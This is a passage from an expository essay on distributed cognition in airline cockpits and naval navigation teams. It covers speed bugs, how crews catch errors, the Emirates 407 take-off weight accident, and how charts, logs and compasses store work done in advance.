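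The pilot not flying can tell from the width of the bug whether he has to speak, but at 500 feet he has to call out a number, such as "plus four". He can estimate it from how far the needle has moved from the centre of the bug towards its edge. The pilot flying is looking mostly at the runway and the glide path, so he can listen for a call such as "five knots fast" instead of reading the dial.

Nobody had planned this use of the bug's width. Boeing's engineers had only wanted a marker that was easy to find and didn't hide too much of the scale. Their specification for the dial in the 757 and 767 fixes the width of the bug's tip but not of its base, and the engineering drawings show the base just fitting between the large marks, which are ten knots apart. This use of the bug also depends on the five-knot limit, which happens to be half the distance between two large marks. With a limit of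 seven knots, the pilots would have had to go back to reading the scale.

Judging speed this way is a good example of a useful part of a procedure that no one designed, but the evidence for it is slight. The Boeing dial is not the same as the MD-80's. Hutchins establishes that the dial allows pilots to judge speed this way, but he doesn't report how many do or whether they teach it to each other.

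### One pilot calls, the other moves the handle

The pilot flying calls for a flap setting and the other pilot selects it. This lets the pilot flying keep his hands on the controls while the flaps extend, when the aircraft tends to pitch up or down. Hutchins thinks this was probably the original reason for the arrangement. He adds that the other pilot hears the call before touching the handle, so he can compare it with the needle and bugs on his own dial.

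Suppose the pilot flying has set his second bug at 197 instead of 177. He will call for the flaps 20 knots too early, and his colleague, whose own bug is at 177, can see that the needle is still well above it and ask why. The check is weaker if the pilot flying sets the bug too low, at 157. His call then comes 20 knots too late, when the aircraft is already below the minimum speed for its flap setting. His colleague will catch the mistake in time only if he notices the needle passing his own bug without a call to prompt him to look.

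The check also depends on the two dials being set separately. If both pilots copy their speeds from the card for the wrong weight, their bugs and the calls will still agree. Henriqson and colleagues (2011), in *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*, studied the related problem of miscalculated take-off speeds by analysing 22 events in which something had gone wrong.

Some airlines add a check when the slats first extend. Both pilots must confirm on an indicator that the slats have moved before the aircraft slows below the clean minimum speed, 227 in the example. This gives them a chance to notice that their first bugs disagree, glance at the card, or compare the card with the weight display. Hutchins says it is probably impossible to predict how many of these further checks a crew will make. The number depends on how much time the pilots have and whether they feel things are going well.

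### A manual and a recorded crew

That remark points to the paper's main limit. Hutchins's stylised account combines procedures from a major airline's operations manual with what he knew as a pilot and had seen on his flights. It is good evidence of how information can travel through the cockpit and what each route would require of a pilot, but much weaker evidence of which routes crews actually take. He writes that there are several chances to compare speeds, but a real crew may use one of them or none.

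*Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), by Hutchins and Tove Klausen, instead studies an actual performance by a crew of airline pilots, whom they recorded in a realistic flight simulator. They closely analysed the gestures, glances and speech in a short excerpt. The crew had a captain, a first officer and a second officer, who looked after the aircraft's systems. In the excerpt, the aircraft is climbing and the crew asks air traffic control for permission to go higher. Hutchins and Klausen trace the new altitude from the controller's voice to the crew and its instruments, and then to the climb itself.

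Hutchins and Klausen found that several crew members could hear the same radio message, so information did not simply pass from one person to the next. Because the crew knew the routine, they had expectations about what would come next and what their colleagues already knew. These expectations helped them interpret brief remarks and act without asking for an explanation. Hutchins and Klausen concluded that such a crew's performance depends partly on who has access to which information and the physical form it takes, as well as on each pilot's abilities.

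This fills part of the gap because it shows a crew actually using its shared access to information. But the excerpt concerns a climb, so it doesn't show that crews check their landing speeds as the MD-80 paper describes. We also can't tell from one excerpt how often such cooperation fails, and Hutchins and Klausen did not compare the crew with one that divided the work differently.

### Is it the cockpit that remembers?

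Hutchins calls the whole process a memory because the crew records information in the cockpit, keeps it there, and later uses it to guide its actions. In his view, speed bugs let the crew do the same job while relying less on the pilot's memory. He therefore rejects the usual description of them as memory aids, because they don't help the pilot remember the speeds.

We can test this by imagining that parts of the system fail. If both pilots forget all four numbers as soon as the bugs are set, the approach can go on as before. If a bug slips by 20 knots, the crew is in trouble unless someone notices, and a pilot with a rough idea of the right speed is more likely to notice. If the pilots forget which setting goes with which bug, the bugs are useless to them. So Hutchins is right about the numbers, which the card and the dial keep much more reliably than the pilots do. But the pilots must still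 remember what the bugs mean, as Hutchins says, so "The cockpit, and not the pilot, remembers" is too strong if it covers both the numbers and their meaning.

Graham Button objects to the vocabulary altogether. In his *Book Review* of *Cognition in the Wild*, he calls Hutchins a "cognitive science imperialist" for claiming a subject that sociologists have long studied, namely how people act together. Harold Garfinkel, for instance, held that people design their actions so that others can see and report what they are doing. On this view, a call for flaps works because the crew recognise it as a step in a shared routine, and saying that it transmits a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

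Button returned to the subject in a 2008 article, *Against 'Distributed Cognition'*. The blog Phatic Workshop (2016) quotes his use of Wittgenstein's example of the beetle. In this example, everyone has a box with something in it called a beetle, and nobody can look into anyone else's box, so whatever is in the boxes can play no part in what the word means. Button argues that, in the same way, we know someone is in pain from the circumstances and how they act, without access to the sensation. He thinks people who talk of inner representations mistakenly look outside the setting for what organises it.

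This argument has force against theories of what goes on in a pilot's head, but little against most of Hutchins's account, which describes cards, voices and markers that anyone in the cockpit can see or hear. Button can still say that "memory" is the wrong word for a marker on a dial, but that objection doesn't challenge the description of what the marker does.

Another group of critics accepts that minds represent things and process information, but denies that this makes a tool part of a mind. Blomberg reports two versions of this objection in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that Hutchins has a theory of naturally occurring computation, but that truly cognitive processes all happen, as a matter of fact, in people's brains. Robert Rupert grants that human thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings, in ways that nobody expected, but maintains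 that the thinking itself stays inside the person. On this view, a pilot relies on his speed bug, but the bug is not part of his mind.

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, similarly takes a cognitive process to involve states that are about something in their own right, not because somebody interprets them. A bug at 128 fails this test, since it stands for a landing speed only because pilots treat it that way. Ludwig also argues that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several people brought about the solution, not that the group is a further agent that solved it. By this reasoning, "the crew remembered its speeds" can be true even if the two pilots are the only agents in the cockpit.

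### Replies

The best-known reply is a principle from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which Blomberg also discusses. They argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we shouldn't deny that it is cognitive just because it happens outside the head. If a pilot pictured a dial with four marks on it and consulted the picture as the aircraft slowed, everyone would call that remembering. The real dial does the same job better.

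Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, gives a reason to doubt that a rough similarity of function puts a group's memory and a person's memory in one scientific kind. The two minerals called jade, for example, share a name and a use but are different kinds of thing. Hutchins's own account supports the doubt, because he stresses how differently the cockpit's memory and a pilot's memory behave. A speed bug doesn't fade or need rehearsal, and a distraction doesn't shift it. Crews use bugs because of these differences, but the differences also make it less likely that one theory of memory will cover both.

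Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, propose to start with particular abilities, such as memory and problem solving, rather than a definition of cognition, and to ask whether researchers can usefully ascribe those abilities to groups. One of their examples is people walking across a lawn. Each walker wants a short route but prefers ground that others have already worn down, and under the right conditions the paths come close to the network with the shortest total length. None of the walkers knows that there is a problem of finding such a network. Ludwig answers, as he does for crews, that we need only say that many people together produced the paths.

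Others would use observation to decide whether thinking belongs to a group or an individual. Conlin, Gupta and Hammer (2010), in *Where to find the mind*, suggest looking for patterns of behaviour that are coherent, last, resist disturbance and change all at once. They analysed video of four physics students who at first worked through a worksheet with their eyes down, speaking only occasionally and in flat voices. When one of them tried to start a discussion, the others looked up and went back to writing. Later she said that she hated the word "intuitively", and all four began to argue about the physics. Conlin and colleagues conclude that the pattern belonged to the group, since one member alone had failed to change it. In another of their examples, the evidence pointed to a single student.

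They cite the cockpit as the standard case of distributed cognition, but they go too far in saying that no one part of it "knows" the safe landing speed. A pilot who has just read "128" aloud from the card surely knows it. Their method of disturbing one part would still be useful in a cockpit. A researcher could, for instance, cover the card or replace a pilot halfway through the approach, and see whether the crew keeps to the right speeds.

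Another proposal is to draw a system's boundary where the exchange of information drops off. Blomberg finds that Hutchins seems to accept this test, and that the navigation team does badly on it, because the phone circuit between the bearing takers and the plotter carries only a few words and numbers. The cockpit does about as badly, since the two pilots tell each other only a few speeds and the names of flap settings. By this test, each pilot with his own dial is a better candidate for a single system than the whole crew.

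These replies make a reasonable case for using the word "remember" of a cockpit in a technical sense, but none of them shows that a cockpit remembers as a person does. Ronald Giere, another philosopher whom Blomberg cites, accepts calling such a system cognitive, since specialists may define their own term, but he would keep everyday words such as "remember" and "believe" for people.

### What depends on the answer

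Whether the cockpit has a mind matters very little for the division of work, because the order of the steps, the opportunities to compare speeds and the demands on each pilot are the same either way. Blomberg separates the claim that a group and its tools process information from the claim that the group is an agent with a mind, and critics such as Adams and Aizawa can accept the first. He concludes that anyone who wants to understand a particular workplace can trace how information moves through it without settling the philosophical question. Ludwig criticises Button's 2008 article for missing the same distinction and treating an argument against group minds as an argument against distributed cognition. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins later proposed paying less attention to local examples of extended minds and more to the wider system of practices in which people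 think.

The dispute over memory aids is different, because it has practical consequences and an experiment could help decide it. An instructor could let a crew set its speed bugs in a simulator, hide them during the approach, and ask both pilots for the speeds. If they answered correctly, the bugs would be only a convenience. If they could not, the crew would depend on the card and the dial to finish the approach, and anyone who redesigned the cockpit would have to keep something that did the same job.

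Pilots' habits may matter too. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a 2015 study by Wolff-Michael Roth and two colleagues, draws on pilots' comments on recordings of their simulator sessions, and on sessions in which pilots thought aloud. Roth and his colleagues argue that much of flying consists of practised sequences of movement, in which one action leads to the next. Some of their pilots flew more than one type of aircraft, and a sequence learned in one cockpit could start in another where it didn't belong. When a designer replaces the card and the dial, pilots will therefore bring their old habits to the new ones.

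## How do crews catch errors, and which errors get through?

The fixes that a Navy team plots on the chart show little sign of the mistakes made in producing them. Seifert and Hutchins studied teams aboard several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, although every team functioned satisfactorily. The team members had detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves.

Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, so their finding that the team caught "virtually all" errors could mean 95 percent or 99.9 percent. They also had to notice an error themselves to know whether the team had caught it. If a bearing is off by half a degree and the triangle formed by the bearing lines on the chart still looks small, neither the team nor an observer is likely to record a mistake. The finding covers only errors large enough for somebody to see.

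Seifert and Hutchins trace many of the crews' errors to the way the Navy trains its navigators. Sailors can learn some of the skills in school, but they generally have to learn teamwork on the job. Experienced sailors keep leaving and novices keep arriving, so a team has to train its own replacements while it fixes the ship's position. Seifert and Hutchins conclude that whoever organises such work should try to prevent errors and also make sure that people notice and learn from those that remain.

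### What it takes to notice a mistake

Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for detecting an error: access, knowledge, attention and perspective. Access means someone can see or hear the faulty action, or some sign of it. On the bridge, the bearing takers, recorder and plotter share a phone circuit, so a wrong number reaches several people at once. When people do more of their work within sight or hearing of each other, they can catch more errors, but they also distract each other more.

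To catch an error, a crew member needs to know how the job is done or roughly what the answer should be. A sailor who hears the bearing "three-four-five" for a lighthouse that he knows is north-east of the ship can object at once, but a sailor who doesn't know where the lighthouse is has no reason to question the number.

Attention is the first condition to fail when the team is busy. Under stress, people make more errors and have less time to monitor their colleagues, and the two effects multiply. In an invented example, a team makes 10 errors an hour and misses 5 percent of them, so one error gets through every two hours. If a difficult harbour entrance doubles both figures, the team makes 20 errors an hour and misses 10 percent of them, so two get through every hour, four times as many as before.

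Perspective is what a person takes the information to be about. The bearing takers often reported digits without thinking of the direction they stood for, and passed on errors that they could have recognised. The plotter has to turn the same digits back into a direction, so he notices readings that make no sense on the chart. Seifert and Hutchins suggest helping the bearing takers by showing them the full circle of directions on the gyrocompass instead of only part of the scale.

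They also see a danger in this change. Knowing what the reading ought to be helps a bearing taker notice an odd value, but it may also lead him to see the number he expects instead of the one in front of him.

### Why the person who finds an error often knows its cause

A sailor who has noticed a bad bearing still has to work out what went wrong. He usually can, because sailors move up through the team's jobs in the same order that the data passes through them. By the time a sailor becomes a plotter, he has stood on the wing, mistaken one tower for another, and read the scale in a hurry.

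This experience can help a sailor explain a novice's mistake. In one case, a novice marked a turning point much too far west of the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster (the Navy's term for a sailor who specialises in navigation) was watching, and remarked that a ship due back by 1600 would not keep going west until it reached that mark. Seifert and Hutchins think an expert in his position could work out what the novice had done. The novice seemed to have solved a more familiar problem, how far the ship was from a given place. An expert who recognises this can explain the missing step instead of just giving the right answer.

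The team often has no time to explain an error. The person who catches it has his own job to do, and his feedback is sometimes only a complaint or an order to do better. When he does explain, everyone within earshot can learn from it, including those who made no mistake. An apprentice with his own instructor would get fuller explanations, but the job would then take two people instead of one.

Seifert and Hutchins stress that such teams need not have this match between career and data path, which apparently nobody intended. Anyone copying the arrangement could miss it, because a list of the team's jobs and messages would not include it. If a navy trained plotters ashore and sent them straight to the chart table, the procedures would be identical, but the plotters would know much less about how bearings go wrong.

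### Should an expert help with the work or watch it?

On some ships, an evaluator judges the position fixes. He is a qualified navigator with access to the team's work, so he can recognize errors, and his attention is free to look for them. He also checks whether the result fits the physical world, which people busy passing on numbers may not do reliably. Seifert and Hutchins compare him to a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airliner, who are supposed to monitor a task rather than perform it.

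Having one of the best navigators aboard evaluate fixes keeps him from helping to make them. If he helped, the team might make fewer errors in the first place. Because he judges finished fixes, he also finds errors later than someone who checks each step would.

Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the busy team makes 20 errors an hour and misses 10 percent of them, so that two get through. If the extra navigator joins the work and cuts the errors to 14, 1.4 get through. If he watches instead and halves the share missed, only one gets through, so watching is better. But if watching only reduces the share missed to 8 percent, 1.6 get through, and joining in is better. The better choice depends on whether joining in would cut the number of errors by a larger percentage than watching would cut the share missed. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to measure these quantities, so they could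 describe the trade-off but couldn't determine which choice was better.

### When every copy agrees

The checks described so far catch an error only if it produces a disagreement somewhere. A wrong bearing enlarges the triangle because the other two lines come from separate observations. In the cockpit, the crew copies all the landing speeds from one card, so comparing the copies cannot show whether the speeds on the card were right.

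Suppose the pilot not flying reads the weight correctly as about 122,000 lb but opens the booklet at the card for 102,000 lb. By the square-root rule, every speed on this card is lower by a factor of

√(102,000 ÷ 122,000) ≈ 0.914.

The figures for the lighter card in this table are estimates from that rule, not values from a real card.

| Speed bug | Card for 122,000 lb (knots) | Card for 102,000 lb, estimated (knots) |
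|---|---|---|
| Slats in, no flaps | 227 | 208 |
| Slats out, no flaps | 177 | 162 |
| Slats out, flaps 15° | 152 | 139 |
| Vref, flaps 40° | 128 | 117 |

The pilot reads the speeds aloud correctly, his colleague repeats them correctly, and both set their bugs to match. They can then truthfully report at the checklist that the bugs are set and cross-checked. If they also took their target speed from the card, later calls such as "plus four" will be relative to the wrong target. The pattern on the dial looks normal too, because all four bugs are too low and the gaps between them are only two to four knots smaller than they should be.

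Landing at 117 knots instead of 128 is dangerous because it reduces the margin above the stalling speed. If the reference landing speed (Vref) of 128 knots is 1.3 times the stalling speed, a common rule for airliners of that period, the aircraft stalls at about 98 knots and the margin falls from 30 percent to about 19 percent.

A crew that has chosen the wrong speed card can still catch the error with information that didn't come from the card. The weight display is a few inches above it, and either pilot may notice that the display shows 121,600 while the card is for 102,000. A pilot may also remember that the aircraft usually lands faster than this. Repeating the speeds aloud catches mishearings, but it cannot reveal that the card is wrong. A navigation team can miss a compass error in the same way, because the error affects all three bearings alike.

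### Emirates flight 407

*Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), an investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes an accident at Melbourne on 20 March 2009 in which the crew prepared their take-off speeds from a wrong weight. An Airbus A340 was leaving for Dubai with 257 passengers and 18 crew. Its flight computer showed a take-off weight of 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for late changes and type 362.9 into a laptop that calculated the take-off speeds, engine power and flap setting. He typed 262.9, most likely because his finger hit the 2 next to the 3.

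The first officer copied the wrong weight and the laptop's results onto the flight plan. The captain then entered the results into the flight computer, and the two pilots compared his entries with the flight plan. The figures agreed because they all came from the same calculation.

The airline had also given its crews five checks that compared the laptop's calculation with a separate source. Any one of them could have exposed the error.

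| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The captain silently checks the laptop entries, including the weight | He began it, but something probably distracted him |
| The pilots compare the laptop's weight with the flight computer's, aloud | They left it out |
| Both pilots silently compare the computer's weight with the one on the flight plan | Investigators could not tell whether they did this |
| The first officer reads out the same two weights | He corrected the figure on the flight plan without looking into the difference |
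| The pilots compare two values of a speed that depends on the weight | The captain accepted a difference of 40 knots |

In the fourth check, the first officer correctly read 361.9 from the flight computer. He then looked at 262.9 on the flight plan, said "326.9", and immediately corrected himself to 362.9. He thought he had miscopied the number, so he changed the first handwritten 2 to a 3. He had noticed an error, but he knew the right weight so well that he corrected the copy and left the calculation alone. The captain was listening to the spoken numbers, which now agreed.

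The last check used the "green dot" speed, at which the aircraft with its flaps in gets the most lift for its drag. This speed depends only on weight and altitude. The flight computer gave 265 knots and the laptop 225. The square-root rule predicts almost exactly this difference, since

265 × √(262.9 ÷ 361.9) ≈ 226.

The pilots were supposed to investigate any difference of 3 knots or more between the two speeds. The captain hesitated, then said "yes". The ATSB suggests he may have focused on the last digit, where he expected any difference to appear, and both speeds ended in 5. He also may not have had the laptop's value in front of him, because the flight plan had no set place for it and he had written it on a separate piece of paper.

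The five checks on this flight did not fail independently. If they had, and each missed one wrong weight in ten, only one in 100,000 wrong weights would have got past them all. The pilots' trust in the laptop affected every check, and the same period of activity in the cockpit disrupted the first two. While the captain was checking the laptop, the first officer was confirming the departure clearance with air traffic control, and other people were busy in and around the cockpit. The pilots had rested and the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early, so fatigue and lateness were not to blame.

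The crew also lacked a sense of what the numbers should be. In the previous two months they had flown several types of aircraft at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and both pilots had flown this type at between 200 and 300 tonnes, so 262.9 tonnes did not look odd to them. They told investigators that the take-off figures had become "just numbers", much as the bearing takers treated their readings.

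When the aircraft reached the speed the laptop had calculated, the captain called for the first officer to raise the nose. The aircraft didn't lift off, and its tail struck the runway. The captain ordered full power with about 230 metres of runway left. The aircraft ran off the end, became airborne over the grass, and hit a light and several antennae before it climbed away. Ballard (2021), an ATSB investigator, reports in the presentation *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport* that the crew discovered the wrong weight only while preparing to land again.

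Four pilots were aboard because the flight to Dubai was so long, and none of them raised a concern about the slow acceleration. The ATSB explains that they would have needed a measure of the actual acceleration and a value to compare it with. They had neither, since airliners did not have to provide them. In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, the pilots lacked both access and an expectation. They could judge the acceleration only by feel, at night, and to them it felt like that of a heavy aircraft.

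The two extra pilots might have served as evaluators, but qualified observers will not do that work unless someone assigns it to them. The ATSB thinks the second captain could have caught the error if he had been given the chance to check the calculation himself. However, the airline gave the extra crew no clear role before departure, and its pilots reported that having extra crew present was a distraction.

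One earlier error did help this crew. The captain said he chose full power partly because he remembered reports of a previous take-off incident involving another of the airline's A340s. He had learned from a reported mistake, much as sailors on a bridge learn from mistakes they overhear.

### How often this happens, and what can be changed

The ATSB found that serious events involving wrong take-off figures had occurred at least once a year over the two decades to 2009. The worst was at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, when a Boeing 747 freighter crashed, killing all seven crew members. SKYbrary's *FMS Data Input Errors*, a page in an aviation safety reference, says the airlines' trade association studied 309 safety reports about wrong entries in flight computers between 2007 and 2011. A fifth of the reports concerned performance data such as weights and speeds, and the rest concerned navigation.

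These figures show that the error recurs, but not how often, because they leave out unreported mistakes and the number of flights. They also end in 2011, so they cannot show whether later equipment has made the problem better or worse.

Henriqson and colleagues looked for weak points in the whole process of calculating take-off speeds. They analysed 22 events, observed flights, interviewed people and studied documents. They concluded that the information in the cockpit is always incomplete, that people have to interpret some of what they communicate to each other, and that they do not coordinate in the standard order. All three problems arose at Melbourne, where the flight plan had no place for an important speed, the first officer mistook a real discrepancy for a copying error, and a radio exchange interrupted a check. The researchers also concluded that the controls against failure are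 "accurate but inadequate".

They attribute these weaknesses to the interactions among people and equipment rather than to any one pilot or device. The Melbourne case supports this view, because an ordinary typing slip became dangerous only when no later check caught it. But all 22 events involved failures, so we can't tell from them how many wrong weights crews catch each year. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams that corrected nearly every error, so their study has few examples of errors that got through. Neither study gives the rate at which checks succeed.

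The ATSB's review of the laptop describes one change that would not rely on a pilot's alertness. Pilots entered only the total take-off weight. If they also had to enter the weight without fuel and the weight of the fuel, the program could add the two and compare the sum with the total. On flight 407, the take-off weight was 361.9 tonnes and the weight without fuel was 226.6, so the fuel must have weighed 135.3. The pilot entered a total of 262.9, so the program could have detected the mismatch and stopped. This check works because the fuel figure is new information. Entering the total twice would help much less, since a pilot who had misread it could repeat the mistake.

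Pilots commonly added an extra tonne for late changes to avoid redoing the calculation, so the two weights were never supposed to match. This had weakened the existing comparisons, because a crew used to seeing 361.9 beside 362.9 has to decide each time whether a difference matters.

### When a group agrees too soon

Talking more does not necessarily help crews catch errors. In the fifth chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins tested more generally whether communication helps, using computer simulations of groups trying to interpret a situation. Each simulated person was a small neural network in which compatible ideas strengthened each other and incompatible ones weakened each other. Outside evidence pushed the network towards one interpretation or another until it settled. Once it leaned one way, it gave less weight to evidence for the alternative, a tendency psychologists call confirmation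 bias.

Hutchins then let the networks influence each other and ran the group repeatedly, increasing their persuasiveness each time. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), a blog's reprint of parts of his chapter, reports that as persuasiveness rose, the networks moved faster, in groups, to one of the available interpretations and then hardly responded to further evidence. With less communication, they were more likely to reach different interpretations, provided that they differed in their starting point, the evidence they received, or how their ideas were connected.

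A calculation separate from Hutchins's model shows how agreeing early can hide errors. Three sailors each have to decide which of two towers is the landmark on the chart, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If they decide independently, all three will be wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of cases. In 48 percent of cases they will disagree, which gives them a reason to look again. If the first sailor announces his choice and the others adopt it, they will all be wrong 20 percent of the time, with no disagreement to make them check.

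The opposite arrangement also fails. In *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), further extracts on the same blog, Hutchins considers a group in which one member has the authority to decide for everyone. The members may have explored several interpretations, but the group doesn't benefit from that wider search if they never share them. People need to form their own views before comparing them.

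The simulations refute the claim that more communication always improves a group, since one counterexample is enough, but they are weak evidence about any actual crew. UCSD's course guide *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5* asks students to name aspects of real communication that the model leaves out. According to the guide, the first half of the chapter argues that people work out the meaning of a message together, with help from their surroundings. The simulated networks don't do this; they only influence each other's states. Shalizi's view that the models "do nothing for the argument" is too harsh on the general claim about communication, but fair on the question of how much a bridge team should talk.

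Hutchins asks whether people ever communicate richly enough to behave like his most persuasive networks, and answers "perhaps." His evidence from real groups is a 1982 study in which Buckhout asked witnesses to the same crime to describe the suspect together. Their joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but also contained significantly more false details.

The pilots of Flight 407 skipped a spoken comparison that could have caught the error, but other conversations distracted them, so the case does not support a simple rule that crews should talk more or that they should talk less. When they did compare weights aloud, the first officer read out both numbers and misstated one because of what he expected it to be. If the captain had first read the laptop's weight himself, the pilots would have had conflicting numbers to resolve.

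## How much of the work was done in advance by the makers of the tools?

A plotter can draw a bearing line on a chart in a few seconds. The line is right only because surveyors measured where the lighthouse stands, instrument makers divided the circle into degrees, and a sixteenth-century mapmaker found a way to draw the curved Earth on flat paper without changing the angles. *Precomputation* is work that someone does in advance and stores in a tool, table or chart so the user doesn't have to repeat it. The card of landing speeds in the MD-80 is one example. Hutchins argues that navigators inherit partial results, such as the position of the lighthouse, and the means of working out new ones, such as the chart.

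### What stays true, and for how long

Doing work in advance only helps if the result is still true when someone needs it. The shape of the Earth doesn't change between voyages, so one mapmaker's solution can serve sailors for centuries. A lighthouse stays in place for decades. The height of the tide at nine in the morning matters only that morning, and the ship's position is out of date within a minute. The thinking behind a position fix can therefore be sorted by when people did it.

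| When | Work | What this leaves for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries ago | Dividing the circle into degrees, measuring the Earth, inventing the compass and the chart projection | Reading numbers and drawing straight lines |
| Years ago | Surveying the coast, building and charting landmarks, printing tide tables | Recognising a landmark by name |
| Days ago | Correcting the chart, drawing the planned track, compiling the compass deviation table and the graphs of tides and currents | Comparing a new position with a line, or reading a value off a page |
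| Now | Sighting, reading, reporting, recording and plotting | – |

Sailors aboard do the last few days of preparation themselves, and Hutchins treats this as part of building the setting in which the team will later work. They mark on the chart any buoys that have moved since it was printed. They draw the track the ship should follow into port, so that during the approach the navigator only has to see whether the ship is left or right of a line. They also prepare a deviation table, which lists the magnetic compass's error for each heading of the ship. The error varies with heading because it comes from the pull of the ship's steel on the compass.

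The tide graph shows how much arithmetic a sheet of paper can replace. Printed tide tables give only the times and heights of high and low water. Suppose low water is 1 foot at 0600 and high water is 5 feet at 1212, which is 6.2 hours later. A common approximation puts the height *t* hours after low water at

3 − 2 cos(180° × *t* ÷ 6.2) feet,

or about 1.9 feet at 0800. A sailor who draws the whole curve beforehand and posts it near the chart table has done this calculation for every minute of the morning.

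Surveyors save the navigator even more work. If they fix the positions of 100 landmarks, he can measure any of the 4,950 distances between pairs of them on the chart, although nobody may have measured most of those distances on the ground. Some of the preparation also goes into the coast itself. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Latour objects to Hutchins's idea that the bearing takers directly match the chart to the world. He points out that the landmarks at the tip of Point Loma, outside San Diego, are there because of the map, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers was responsible for both. The builders of a charted tower often meant bearing takers to find it.

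### Why a constant course is a straight line on the chart

Holding one compass course is easiest for a helmsman, so navigators want to be able to draw the path of a ship that always heads in the same direction. This path, called a rhumb line, crosses every meridian at the same angle. On a globe the meridians converge towards the poles, so most rhumb lines are spirals, which can't be drawn with a ruler.

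Many sixteenth-century sailors used "plain charts", on which a degree of longitude had the same length as a degree of latitude everywhere. This is right at the equator, but at latitude *φ* a degree of longitude is only cos *φ* times as long as a degree of latitude, or half as long at 60°.

The mistake could put a ship hundreds of miles from its destination. Suppose a ship leaves a port at 50° north for one 10° further south and 20° further west. On a plain chart, the course is about 63° west of south. If the ship held this course to 40° north, it would cross 28.4° of longitude instead of 20° and end up nearly 390 nautical miles too far west. The right course is about 55° west of south.

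Gerard Mercator, a Flemish mapmaker, published a world map in 1569 that solved the problem. He drew the meridians as parallel vertical lines, which stretches the map from east to west at each latitude *φ* by a factor of 1 ÷ cos *φ*, the secant of *φ* (sec *φ*). He then stretched the map from north to south by the same factor, by spacing the lines of latitude increasingly far apart towards the poles. Equal stretching in both directions leaves the angles at any point unchanged. A rhumb line therefore crosses the meridians at the same constant angle on the chart as on the globe, and because the meridians on the chart are parallel, the rhumb line is straight.

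To find how far from the equator to draw a given latitude, the mapmaker has to add up all the small stretched steps on the way there. For a spherical Earth drawn with radius *R*, the distance is

*y*(*φ*) = *R* ∫₀^*φ* sec *t* d*t* = *R* ln tan(45° + *φ*/2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next table gives these distances in units of one minute (a sixtieth of a degree) of longitude.

| Latitude | Stretching factor | Distance from the equator, plain chart | Distance from the equator, Mercator chart |
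|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.06 | 1,200 | 1,225 |
| 40° | 1.31 | 2,400 | 2,623 |
| 50° | 1.56 | 3,000 | 3,474 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 3,600 | 4,527 |
| 80° | 5.76 | 4,800 | 8,375 |

On the Mercator chart, the two ports in the example are 1,200 units apart east to west and 3,474 − 2,623 = 851 units apart north to south. The tangent of the course angle is 1,200 ÷ 851, which gives the correct 55°. The navigator can skip this calculation by drawing a line between the ports and measuring its angle.

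Mercator published no formula for the spacing of the latitude lines on his 1569 map. The exact formula requires logarithms and calculus, which did not yet exist. Other mapmakers could not copy his spacing accurately until Edward Wright, a Cambridge mathematician, published a table of it in *Certaine Errors in Navigation* (1599). Wright made the table by adding up secants, one minute of latitude at a time. Reaching 60° this way takes 3,600 secants, and the total is only about half a unit too large. Steps of 10° would have required only six secants, but the total would have been 7 percent too large.

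The formula came later still. In about 1645 Henry Bond, who taught navigation in London, noticed that Wright's figures matched a table of logarithms of tangents, and in 1668 James Gregory published a proof. Many sailors still used plain charts into the eighteenth century. A Mercator chart is only as accurate as the longitudes on it, and sailors had no reliable way to measure longitude at sea until the second half of that century.

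A Mercator chart makes angles easy to plot but distances harder to measure. An inch near the top of a world map covers far fewer miles than an inch at the equator, so the navigator has to measure miles against the latitude scale beside his own position, although on a harbour chart the scale hardly changes from top to bottom. The *Palau*'s plotter could line up his protractor with any meridian because Mercator's meridians are all parallel. If they converged, he would have to correct for the angle between the meridian he had used and the one through the lighthouse.

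### Speed and true north

Sailors measured speed with a chip log, which William Bourne described in print in 1574. It is a piece of wood on a knotted line. A sailor throws it over the stern, where it stays roughly still in the water, and counts the knots that run through his fingers before a small sandglass empties. If the glass runs for 28 seconds, the knots have to be

6,076 × 28 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 47.3 feet

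apart for the count to equal the speed in nautical miles per hour. Whoever tied the knots did the division, so the sailor only has to count. Before the log, as a poster in *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees* remarks, sailors gave the distance between ports as so many days' sail in a fair wind, which helped only people who knew the route. With the log, any navigator could multiply speed by time on any sea.

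For decades the knots were too close together, because their spacing depends on the length of a nautical mile, and so on the size of the Earth, which had been underestimated. Early logs had knots about 42 feet apart for a 30-second glass, on the assumption that a mile was 5,000 feet. In 1637 Richard Norwood published a measurement, based on the distance from London to York, that made a mile about 6,120 feet. By his figure the knots should have been 51 feet apart, so a ship that measured 10 knots by the old log was making about 8.2. A second log with the same spacing would have given the same wrong speed, just as two pilots who copy the same wrong card make the same error.

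The magnetic compass had a similar weakness. It points to magnetic north, which differs from true north by an amount, called the variation, that changes from place to place. The Newberry Library's *navigating the coasts and seas* opens its history of marine navigation with Edmond Halley's chart of the variation in the Atlantic, from about 1701. Modern charts show the variation for their area and how much it changes each year.

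The gyrocompass removed the need for this correction. It contains a fast-spinning wheel, mounted so that gravity and the Earth's rotation bring its axle into line with true north. The French physicist Léon Foucault had the idea in 1852, Hermann Anschütz-Kaempfe patented a gyrocompass in Germany in 1904, and the American Elmer Sperry tested his own version on the battleship *Delaware* in 1911. With a gyrocompass, the plotter can draw each bearing exactly as he hears it.

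### Navigators who imagine the islands moving

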